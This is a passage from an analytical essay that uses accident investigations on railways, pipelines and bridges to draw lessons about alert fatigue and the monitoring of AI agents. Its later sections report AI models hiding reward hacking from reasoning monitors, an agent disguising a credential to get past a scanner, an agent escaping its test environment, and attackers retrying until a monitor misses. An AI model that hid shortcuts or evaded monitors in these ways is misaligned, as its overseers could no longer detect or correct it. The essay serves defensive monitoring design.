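This is the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule, but without the base rate. Suppose that one bridge in 100 is unsafe, and that 80 percent of unsafe bridges and 10 percent of safe ones look badly deteriorated. *R* is then 8, so deterioration seems typical of an unsafe bridge, but only about 7.5 percent of the bridges that look deteriorated are unsafe. A manager who judges by appearance might also dismiss an alarm from a bridge with no visible damage.

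All three versions of the heuristic that Verzobio and colleagues tested predict the manager's mistake. That makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't show how real managers respond to alarms. The rest of the evidence from bridges is mostly practitioners' testimony, and none of it records how many alarms managers ignored or how many of those were real. Accident investigators have documented the problem much better on railways and pipelines.

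### Fort Totten

Washington's Metrorail detects trains with track circuits. A transmitter sends an electrical signal through a stretch of rail to a receiver at the other end. A train's wheels divert the signal, so the system treats the track as occupied when the signal disappears. On 17 June 2009, workers replaced a component of a circuit near Fort Totten station. From then on the circuit missed almost every train, according to *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

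For five days this did no harm. An undetected train received no speed command and so began to stop automatically, but it coasted onto the next circuit before coming to rest. On 22 June a train entered the faulty circuit slowly because of congestion and stopped with its whole length inside it. The control system treated the track as empty and commanded the following train to travel at 55 miles an hour. The trains collided, and nine people were killed.

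Each week the control centre's software raised about 8,000 alarms about faulty circuits, or about one every 76 seconds. About 5,000 were for circuits that seemed occupied with no train nearby, and about 3,000 were for circuits that seemed empty when a train should have been there. The transit authority had classed these alarms as minor because there were so many. If no controller acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the software acknowledged and deleted it. The circuit's symbol on the screen also went back to normal whenever the circuit appeared to be working.

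Many of these alarms were correct, because the circuits were malfunctioning, but they were useless as warnings of a collision. The NTSB could not establish what controllers were supposed to do about them. It concluded that the number of alarms "would have thoroughly desensitized" the controllers, and that nobody could have expected them to foresee the crash. In this case, the system's design caused alert fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many alarms that needed no action.

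The repair process failed as well. Someone had opened a work order for the circuit on 17 June, but managers reviewed only work orders linked to an incident ticket, and this one had none. Technicians tested the circuit that day without knowing about the work order. They simulated a train near one end, and the circuit detected it. After the crash, investigators repeated the test in the middle of the circuit, and the circuit did not detect the simulated train.

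The authority had a better alarm available. In 2005, two train operators had stopped just short of collisions near Rosslyn station after another circuit failed to detect trains. Engineers then wrote software to detect when a circuit shows as empty less than three seconds after the next one becomes occupied. A four-car train can't clear a circuit that quickly, so this pattern suggests that the system has stopped detecting a train. The engineers recommended running the software once a month, but an official later found no record that anyone had done so.

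### Marshall

Controllers at Fort Totten had stopped noticing the alarms, whereas staff at the Canadian pipeline company Enbridge discussed theirs repeatedly and still reached the wrong conclusion. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) describes how an oil pipeline ruptured at Marshall, Michigan, on 25 July 2010, during a planned shutdown. Control centre staff in Edmonton did not recognise the rupture for more than 17 hours. In that time they restarted the pipeline twice, and the restarts accounted for 81 percent of the roughly 843,000 gallons that escaped.

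They blamed column separation, a pocket of vapour in the pipe. Column separation and a rupture can both cause low pressure and a mismatch between the amounts of oil entering and leaving the pipe. But the usual remedy for column separation is to pump in more oil, which makes a ruptured pipe spill more.

| What staff observed | How they explained it | A check that could have tested the explanation |
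|---|---|---|
| Pressure alarms at the moment of rupture | The planned shutdown | The pressure record, which contained a sudden large drop |
| A severe leak alarm minutes later | Column separation | A map of elevations, since vapour pockets usually form where the height changes and Marshall is fairly flat |
| Almost no pressure after the first restart | A large vapour pocket | The estimated refilling time of 20 minutes, which passed without a recovery |
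| About 396,000 gallons an hour going in, but only 71,062 gallons received in total | Oil was filling the pipe | A limit on how much oil the pipe could absorb |
| No phone calls about a leak by 10:16 the next morning | No rupture | A call to local emergency services |

Residents had been reporting a strong smell of gas or oil since 9:25 the previous evening, but they had called 911, not Enbridge. A lack of calls to the control centre is evidence against a leak only if the people who notice a leak would contact the control centre.

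Column separation was a reasonable first guess. In Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, the pipeline expert Kuprewicz estimates that 99 of 100 leak alarms are false, and the line had had three column separations in the previous year. But with this much contrary evidence, Enbridge's staff should have stopped considering a leak unlikely. If the probability of a leak starts at 1 percent, one observation that is 20 times as likely with a leak as without one raises it to 17 percent, and a second, independent one raises it to 80 percent. The staff instead explained each observation separately, so their doubts never accumulated.

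Enbridge had made the same mistake before. The Tyee (2012) quotes the NTSB's account of a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, when controllers blamed column separation and instrument error and kept pumping for more than an hour. The company then required staff to shut down a pipeline if they couldn't resolve such a problem within ten minutes. At Marshall, staff used an unapproved draft procedure that allowed more time. One operator told NTSB investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the ten-minute limit.

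Some staff did suspect a leak. The night operator told a colleague that either the line had drained or "I'm leaking". A terminal operator said he raised the possibility too, and that the analyst responsible for the leak-detection software dismissed it. Operators had the authority to stop the flow without fear of punishment, but in practice the shift leaders and the on-call supervisor deferred to the analyst, whose job was to decide whether the alarm was valid, not whether to restart the pipeline. The NTSB recommended training control-room staff together, as airlines train their crews, so that they practise challenging each other's conclusions.

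AI developers also have convenient explanations for alerts. At OpenAI, employees' tests trigger many of the alerts, so a reviewer could easily assume that the next one is a test too. Before closing an alert for that reason, the reviewer should find the employee and confirm that the test took place.

### Stavå

*Asset management, condition monitoring and Digital Twins* (Hagen and Andersen, 2024) describes the monitoring system on Norway's Stavå Bridge, a 1942 concrete arch that carries the main road between the north and south of the country. The system raises an alert when the bridge's average acceleration over one second exceeds 0.25 metres per second squared. Heavy trucks and bad weather normally caused about one alert a day.

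On 7 April 2021 the alerts became more frequent, and by midday on 8 April they were less than 20 minutes apart. Tests found no fault in the monitoring system. Camera images supported the conclusion that ordinary cars were now shaking the bridge as only trucks had before. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration closed the bridge, reopened it a few days later with a temporary fix, strict vehicle restrictions and round-the-clock traffic control, and built a replacement within about a year.

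The low normal rate made the change easy to see. If alerts arrive independently at an average of one a day, the chance of three or more in a given hour is about one in 85,000. Trucks sometimes travel in convoys, so the actual chance would be higher, but a run of such hours would still be remarkable. Metrorail's controllers received about 48 track circuit alarms an hour, so three more would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

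The roads administration also had reasons to take this bridge seriously. It had chosen to monitor Stavå because it suspected that damage there could develop quickly. In November 2018 the sensors had recorded extreme vibrations, probably from a military convoy, and inspectors then found three new cracks. This probably made the 2021 alerts more credible to staff.

Hagen and Andersen acknowledge that the system detected the damage too late to avoid an emergency. An internal analysis by the roads administration found that acting earlier could have saved more than €10 million. The administration had little basis for deciding what acceleration was dangerous, because structural engineers don't normally assess bridges that way. Hagen works for SAP, which supplied the monitoring software, and Andersen works for the bridge's owner, so both had a reason to describe events favourably. Still, the alerts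 led to a closure within about two days, which is rare in the published record.

### A thousand people and one dangerous command

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic measured how well people respond when an AI agent asks for permission to act. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

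The testers blocked 13.6 percent of the commands, while the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic's figures are enough to work out how often the two agreed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers as a second check would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0 to 10.4 percent, because they caught just 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

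The testers did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits alert fatigue, but session length may not be the only cause. Testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through them fastest, and Anthropic does not report how many people were in each group or whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

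Anthropic was evaluating its own product, in a setting that probably made people less careful than usual. The testers had no code to lose, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so the comparison leaves out false alarms. Someone guarding their own company's database would probably catch more than 13.6 percent, but moderately better attention would not close the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent.

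Data from ordinary use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission requests, which proves little on its own, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99 percent if 99 percent were harmless. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. The two rates don't measure the same thing, since users may reject a plan simply because they want something else. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with an occasional decision about the direction of the work than with a long series of small ones.

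Many users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set up rules that approve some shell commands in advance, and most of those rules effectively allowed any code to run. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the sample contained only flagged sessions, so auto mode may not explain the whole difference.

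The study also shows a weakness in auto mode's fallback to manual approval after repeated blocks. By then the user may be deep into a long session, when the testers caught about one dangerous command in twenty. The user would also be reviewing commands that the classifier has just blocked. It would be safer to pause the session and present the blocked commands together for a single decision, more like a plan than another routine request.

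### Fewer alarms, graded by consequence

Operators should find out where alarms come from before raising a threshold to reduce them. At Metrorail, about 100 of some 3,000 track circuits produced most of the alarms. Repairing those circuits would have removed those alarms and made the system safer. An AI developer could similarly look for the tool, customer or type of task behind most of a monitor's alerts.

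Industrial standards limit how many alarms one person should have to handle. ISA-18.2, an American standard for control rooms in process plants such as refineries, treats about 150 alarms a day per operator as very likely acceptable and about 300 as the most an operator can manage. It also reserves the word "alarm" for conditions that require a response. If Metrorail's track circuit alarms were spread evenly across its three control desks, each desk received about 380 a day, in addition to other alarms.

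Such a limit would have helped at Fort Totten but not at Marshall, where leak alarms on the ruptured line were rare. At its worst, Stavå produced alerts at a rate of about 72 a day, well within the limit. The limits may also be too high for permission requests, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers caught after only 50 requests.

Grading alarms lets staff respond to the serious ones first, if the grade reflects the possible harm. Metrorail graded its alarms by how common they were, which put a warning that train detection had been lost in the same class as one about a flickering circuit. The table is a suggestion for an AI monitor, and its deadlines are only examples.

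| Level | Example | Automatic response | Who decides, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | An agent retries a blocked action once | None | A reviewer reads a sample every week |
| Review | An agent explores machines unrelated to its task | The agent loses access to those machines | The reviewer on duty, the same day |
| Urgent | An agent disguises a password to get it past a scanner | The session pauses | The engineer on call, within 15 minutes |
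| Critical | An agent gets out of its test environment | All related jobs stop | The head of the incident team, before any restart |

### A name and a deadline

After the emergency at Stavå, Hagen and Andersen wrote that an owner should settle in advance who assesses a warning, whom they call at night, what that person may decide, and who makes sure that the monitoring system is running. No one was responsible for the Fort Totten work order in this way, and it stayed in a database for five days without appearing on any list that a manager read.

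A deadline also needs a consequence for missing it. Metrorail's software treated 60 seconds of silence as an acknowledgement, so an alarm that nobody saw ended up in the same state as one that a controller had dealt with. If the engineer on call doesn't answer an alarm about an AI agent within 15 minutes, the agent's session should stay paused and the alarm should go to someone more senior.

The person named also needs the authority to act and the confidence to use it. Enbridge's operators had the authority, but they let an analyst's opinion override their own doubts. One remedy is to let any team member order a stop and to require several people to agree before a restart. The second restart at Marshall might not have happened if it had required approval from both the night operator and the terminal operator.

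### Automatic responses

Enbridge relied on its control room staff to enforce the ten-minute limit on themselves, and they found reasons to exceed it. Software could have stopped the pumps after ten minutes unless someone outside the control room approved an extension. Automatic responses are most useful when a delay is dangerous and a needless stop does little harm, and both conditions hold in most sessions with a coding agent.

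OpenAI has built such a system for its own research. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

That is fast enough for many failures, though an agent can delete files in less time. The longer delay may come before anyone orders the halt. At Marshall, the control centre closed the valves on either side of the rupture about a minute after a gas company worker phoned to report oil in a creek, but people had taken 17 hours to decide to close them. A developer should measure the time from the first alarm to the halt, and decide which alarms can trigger a halt without waiting for a person.

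An automatic response can also cause harm, even when it seems safe. At Fort Totten, a train stopped automatically because it received no speed command, which left it standing on the one stretch of track where the system couldn't detect it. Halting an AI agent halfway through a database update could leave the data in a worse state than letting the agent finish. Developers should test the halt itself, including partway through operations like this.

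People also tend to watch an automatic system less closely once it has proved reliable, and the NTSB cites research that operators are then likely to miss its failures. Anthropic nevertheless recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to working systems. This is more likely to work if the reviews are rare and the reviewer knows why each one matters.

### Auditing closed alarms

A team that closes real alarms by mistake will not learn of it from its own records, which list those alarms as false, so someone who did not make the original decision needs to check them. This nearly worked at Marshall. An operator who came on duty at about eight in the morning examined the earlier pressure data, saw the sudden drop and told his shift leader. Another shift leader asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the pipeline, but the manager thought it unnecessary and was willing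 to let the control centre restart the line. An auditor therefore needs the power to order an inspection.

Auditors of AI monitors have to choose which alarms to read. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms from monitors of AI agents on two benchmarks. Between 39 and 58 percent were false, depending on the monitor and the benchmark. The share would probably be much higher in ordinary use, where unsafe runs are rarer. False and real alarms had similar scores, so no threshold would have separated them cleanly.

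The researchers trained a second model to put likely false alarms at the front of the queue. It learns from trajectories that people have confirmed as safe and from unlabelled alarms, some real and some false. The monitor did not flag the confirmed safe examples, so they look different from false alarms, which are safe trajectories that it did flag. The method therefore adjusts the safe examples to look more like flagged ones. It also avoids treating every unlabelled alarm as unsafe, and it combines the rankings of several models. When reviewers could read only 5 percent of the alarms, the method found a third more false alarms than the best competing method of its type.

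This helps developers find and fix the causes of false alarms, and it leaves every original alarm in place. Automatically closing the alarms at the top of the list would be risky, because a real failure that resembles harmless work would end up there too. An audit for wrongly closed alarms should include a random sample of all closed alarms and a larger share of the serious ones.

Auditors can also test the reviewers directly. Anthropic's study replaced one harmless request with a dangerous one, and a developer could do the same in its own review queue, with the action disabled. If reviewers caught 54 of 60 planted requests, their miss rate would be about 10 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 20 percent. The developer could then compare catch rates at the beginning and end of a shift, and shorten shifts if attention fell.

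## Allowing for how AI systems differ from bridges

Unlike a bridge, an AI model may behave differently when it is monitored, because developers can train it on the monitor's verdicts and users can search for requests that the monitor misses. Developers also often build monitors from models similar to the ones being monitored, and every copy of a model has the same flaws. AI developers therefore have to adapt bridge engineers' methods before relying on them.

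### Training that hides misbehaviour

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning during training. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Because of the error, the model could lose reward by mentioning a shortcut.

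Google estimated the effect by analysing a small training run that was not part of any production model. The figures below are from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---:|
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | Down 61% |
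| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 26 percent more later. It would have mentioned 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the later 126. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have found 10 percent fewer shortcuts, although the model was taking more. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

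Leaving false alarms aside, the number of alarms to expect is

alarms = *N* × *m* × *d*

where *N* is the number of cases, *m* the share with misbehaviour and *d* the share of misbehaviour that the monitor detects. Penalising alarms can reduce either *m* or *d*, and the alarm count does not reveal which has changed. The bridge equivalent would be a contractor who strengthened only the parts that carry sensors.

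Google could tell the difference because it had also examined the solutions. A developer who trains a model on one monitor's verdicts should likewise keep a separate check out of training and base it on different evidence. A second monitor that also reads the reasoning would have missed the same shortcuts, because the reasoning didn't mention them.

Training can also make a model easier to monitor, depending on what it rewards. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a method that made an assistant easier to monitor by training it to answer questions about itself and rewarding answers that matched its actual behaviour. Under this method, a model gains by reporting a shortcut accurately, unlike the model in Google's accident, which gained by not mentioning it.

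Models may become harder to monitor even if nobody penalises their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning. By November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) expected monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent. It found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, can increase the model's control over its written reasoning. Better initial training on text also lets a model do more without writing its reasoning down. A model's control over its reasoning and its ability to work without writing it down are both imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would work.

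Models also differ in how much control they have over their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any current model, but that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not yet exist. A developer who relies on written reasoning should run such a test on each new model, much as a bridge engineer would check that a sensor is still attached.

### Deliberate attempts to get past a monitor

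Rust forms on a bridge regardless of where the sensors are, but some users of AI systems look for the cases that a monitor misses. The monitor can therefore miss a far higher share of their cases than it did when measured on ordinary ones.

A monitor might always catch 95 of 100 types of harmful request and always miss the other five. It would then miss 5 percent of requests from someone who picks types at random, but every request from someone who has found one of the five and uses only that type.

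Persistence helps an attacker even without such knowledge. If the monitor misses each attempt with probability *m*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one miss in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ

If a monitor misses 1 percent of attacks, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one past it. But the attacker will also trigger 99 alarms on average before the first success. An operator who can tell that these attempts come from one person has much stronger evidence than any single alarm provides, and can suspend the account long before an attempt succeeds.

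Engineers of critical systems define a "design basis threat", the worst attack that a system has to withstand, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. An AI developer could similarly specify how long an attacker will try and how much they know about the monitor, then hire testers who fit that description. The developer should report the miss rate from this test separately from the rate on ordinary cases, and should repeat the test because attackers learn. The vulnerability count for Constitutional Classifiers++ is closer to this kind of measurement than a miss rate on ordinary cases is.

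An agent can work against a monitor in a similar way without any hostile user, as OpenAI's model did when it disguised a login credential. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise that examined how much agent activity OpenAI's internal monitor covered and whether agents could disable or subvert it. The two testers, one from the evaluation organisation METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities. They had access to OpenAI's code and the monitor's instructions, so the exercise does not show how often an agent without that access would succeed. It also covered the monitor only as it stood on 21 July, before OpenAI completed changes that were already under way.

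### Monitors with the same blind spots

A second monitor adds little if it misses the same failures as the first. Suppose that an alarm from either monitor is enough, and that they miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of real failures. The share that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to study how often two models accept the same false claim. They tested 15 open models from five families. With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families.

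The table applies those correlations to an invented first monitor that misses 10 percent of failures.

| Second monitor | Correlation | Failures that both miss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Misses 10%, independent errors | 0 | 1.0% |
| Misses 10%, different family | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Misses 10%, same family | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Misses 5%, same family | 0.36 | 2.9% |
| Misses 10%, identical errors | 1 | 10.0% |

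In this example, a more accurate monitor from the same family is a better choice than an equally accurate one from another family. Gorbett and colleagues found much the same. Pairing models from different families lowered the rate of jointly accepted false claims only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one kind of probe, and raised it slightly with another. Reading activations instead of text reduced shared errors because the probes were more accurate, but the remaining errors were at least as correlated. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of probes with pairs of text outputs, so their results don't contradict the benefit that Cunningham and colleagues found in combining a probe with an LLM classifier.

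Adding more models has limited value too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. If *r* is the average correlation between the errors of *k* judges, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18, and no number of further judges with the same correlation would raise it above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single judge 71.8 percent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family or the style of the instructions did not eliminate the shared errors.

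None of these studies measured monitors of AI agents, but they do show that developers should measure how much two monitors' misses overlap, not assume that monitors from different companies are independent. The overlap may also grow as models become more capable. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. It also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

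A model that checks its own work also tends to judge it too leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate actions either in a fresh conversation or directly after taking them. GPT-5 and other models generally judged the same actions more harshly in a fresh conversation. In one setting, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve code written in response to hidden malicious instructions. Telling a model that it had written something did not by itself produce the bias. The bias was also much weaker for actions the model had not produced itself, so testing a self-monitor on a fixed set of examples could make it look better than it is. Developers should show the monitor each action in a new conversation and test it on actions the same model has just produced.

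Bloomfield and Rushby, who have long worked on the safety of critical systems, recommend independently developed safeguards. They have little doubt that this diversity makes a system more reliable overall, but engineers struggle to say by how much and can't simply assume that failures are independent. At Taum Sauk, for instance, one organisation could set both the main sensors and the backup incorrectly. So diversity probably does more to improve safety than to help anyone demonstrate it.

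Bloomfield and Rushby also favour guards, which are simple external checks that engineers can understand thoroughly. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) shows how such a check can make up for a weakness in LLM monitors. Nine monitors had to detect values of the wrong kind for the field requested, such as a date where a name belonged. They averaged 60.9 percent, not far above guessing, and the best reached 70 percent. A 20-line program that can do only this task got every case right.

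A monitor that is similar to the system it monitors also has advantages. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, an observer with access to the assistant's internals did substantially better than outside models trained on the same data. A bridge's designer may likewise know where to look for damage but repeat the assumption that caused it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a combination of activation probes, a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. The layers that rely on language models could still make the same mistakes as each other.

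### One weakness in every copy

Each bridge ages under its own traffic and weather. Even bridges of one design, such as the American bridges with two main girders, are unlikely to become dangerous on the same day. But copies of an AI model are identical, so an input that makes one copy fail can make them all fail.

Suppose that each of 1,000 systems has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a year. The expected number of failures is ten, whether or not the systems share their weaknesses. If they fail independently, the chance of a year without any failure is about one in 23,000. If they all share one weakness, there is a 99 percent chance that none fail and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 do. A year without failures would therefore be strong evidence of safety if the systems fail independently, but almost no evidence if they share the weakness.

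Real deployments fall between these extremes, because customers give the same model different tools and instructions. Even so, a developer should not treat 1,000 copies of a monitor as 1,000 independent tests of its design. After confirming a failure in one copy, the developer should check every other copy's logs for the same failure.

Updates can also introduce a shared fault. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the CrowdStrike crash of July 2024, in which a faulty update to security software disabled millions of computers. An AI developer could limit this risk by trying each monitor update on a small part of the traffic first, while the old version checks the rest. Small error rates also matter more at scale. If a monitor lets through one seriously harmful answer per million, a service that produces 500 million answers a day will deliver 500 harmful ones each day.

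### What AI developers can do that bridge engineers cannot

Shared weaknesses are easier to repair, because one correction can reach every copy. On Kentucky's I-24 bridge, by contrast, every repair to the monitoring system required a lane closure. In *The Oversight Gap*, adding one sentence that told the monitors what to compare raised the average score of seven models from 58.9 to 83.8 percent, but someone had to know what to put in that sentence. A quick correction can also introduce new errors, so the corrected monitor still needs to be retested.

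AI developers can also keep far more complete records than bridge engineers can. A log can contain everything an agent wrote, every command it ran and every result it received. Bridge researchers still try new methods on old readings from the Z24, but they can't go back and measure a part that had no sensor. An AI developer can search old logs for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had thought of at the time, as Anthropic did after its test incidents. A developer that still has the model can also rerun the recorded text through it to compute the activations for a new probe. Both methods require the developer to have kept the logs, which do not contain reasoning that the model never wrote down.

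Replaying recorded actions through a monitor is more reliable than asking an agent to repeat the task, because the actions stay the same. Any change in the result comes from the monitor or its random variation. In OpenAI's earlier replays, a change could also come from the agent. OpenAI now tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic.

The large number of similar cases helps most with false alarms. A busy AI service could record 1.6 million harmless cases in a day, while collecting that many on the Chillon viaduct would take 100 days. Seeded tests are also easy to repeat on AI systems, but neither advantage makes confirmed real failures more common.

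### Whether the comparison misleads

A critic could argue that bridges are the wrong model altogether. Bridge monitoring depends on a stable link between damage and measurement, so that a given loss of stiffness lowers a frequency by the same amount this year and next. Engineers can separate that change from weather effects because neither the damage nor the weather depends on the monitor. In an AI system, the monitor can change the link, either through training or because attackers learn from its decisions. A carefully measured miss rate may then be out of date within weeks, and its apparent precision could make people overconfident.

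Applying good bridge practice to AI systems could even do harm. Engineers repair the faults that a monitor correctly flags, which makes the bridge safer. But a developer who trains a model until the monitor stops flagging it may get the result that Google did. On this view, fraud detection and computer security would be better guides, because people in those fields expect their opponents to adapt.

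The critic is right about training and about miss rates under attack, and the bridge record is almost no help with either. But AI monitors often fail without an adversary. One of Google DeepMind's probes flagged most long harmless prompts because they were long. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, although nobody was trying to wear them down. A monitor's precision also falls when the failures it looks for are rare, whatever their cause.

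These ordinary faults also help an attacker. If reviewers receive more alerts than they can read, an alert about a real attack waits in the same queue. A capable attacker can always submit an ordinary harmful request, and so should get past the monitor at least as often as an ordinary user does.

An attack changes the numbers that go into Bayes' rule. At auto mode's March error rates, 17 percent of alarms are real if one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Suppose an attack raises the share of dangerous actions to one in 50 and cuts detection from 83 to 40 percent, but leaves the false alarm rate unchanged. The monitor then misses far more dangerous actions, but 67 percent of its alarms are real. Reviewers who had learned to expect false alarms would have to start believing them at short notice, which the control room staff at Marshall failed to do.
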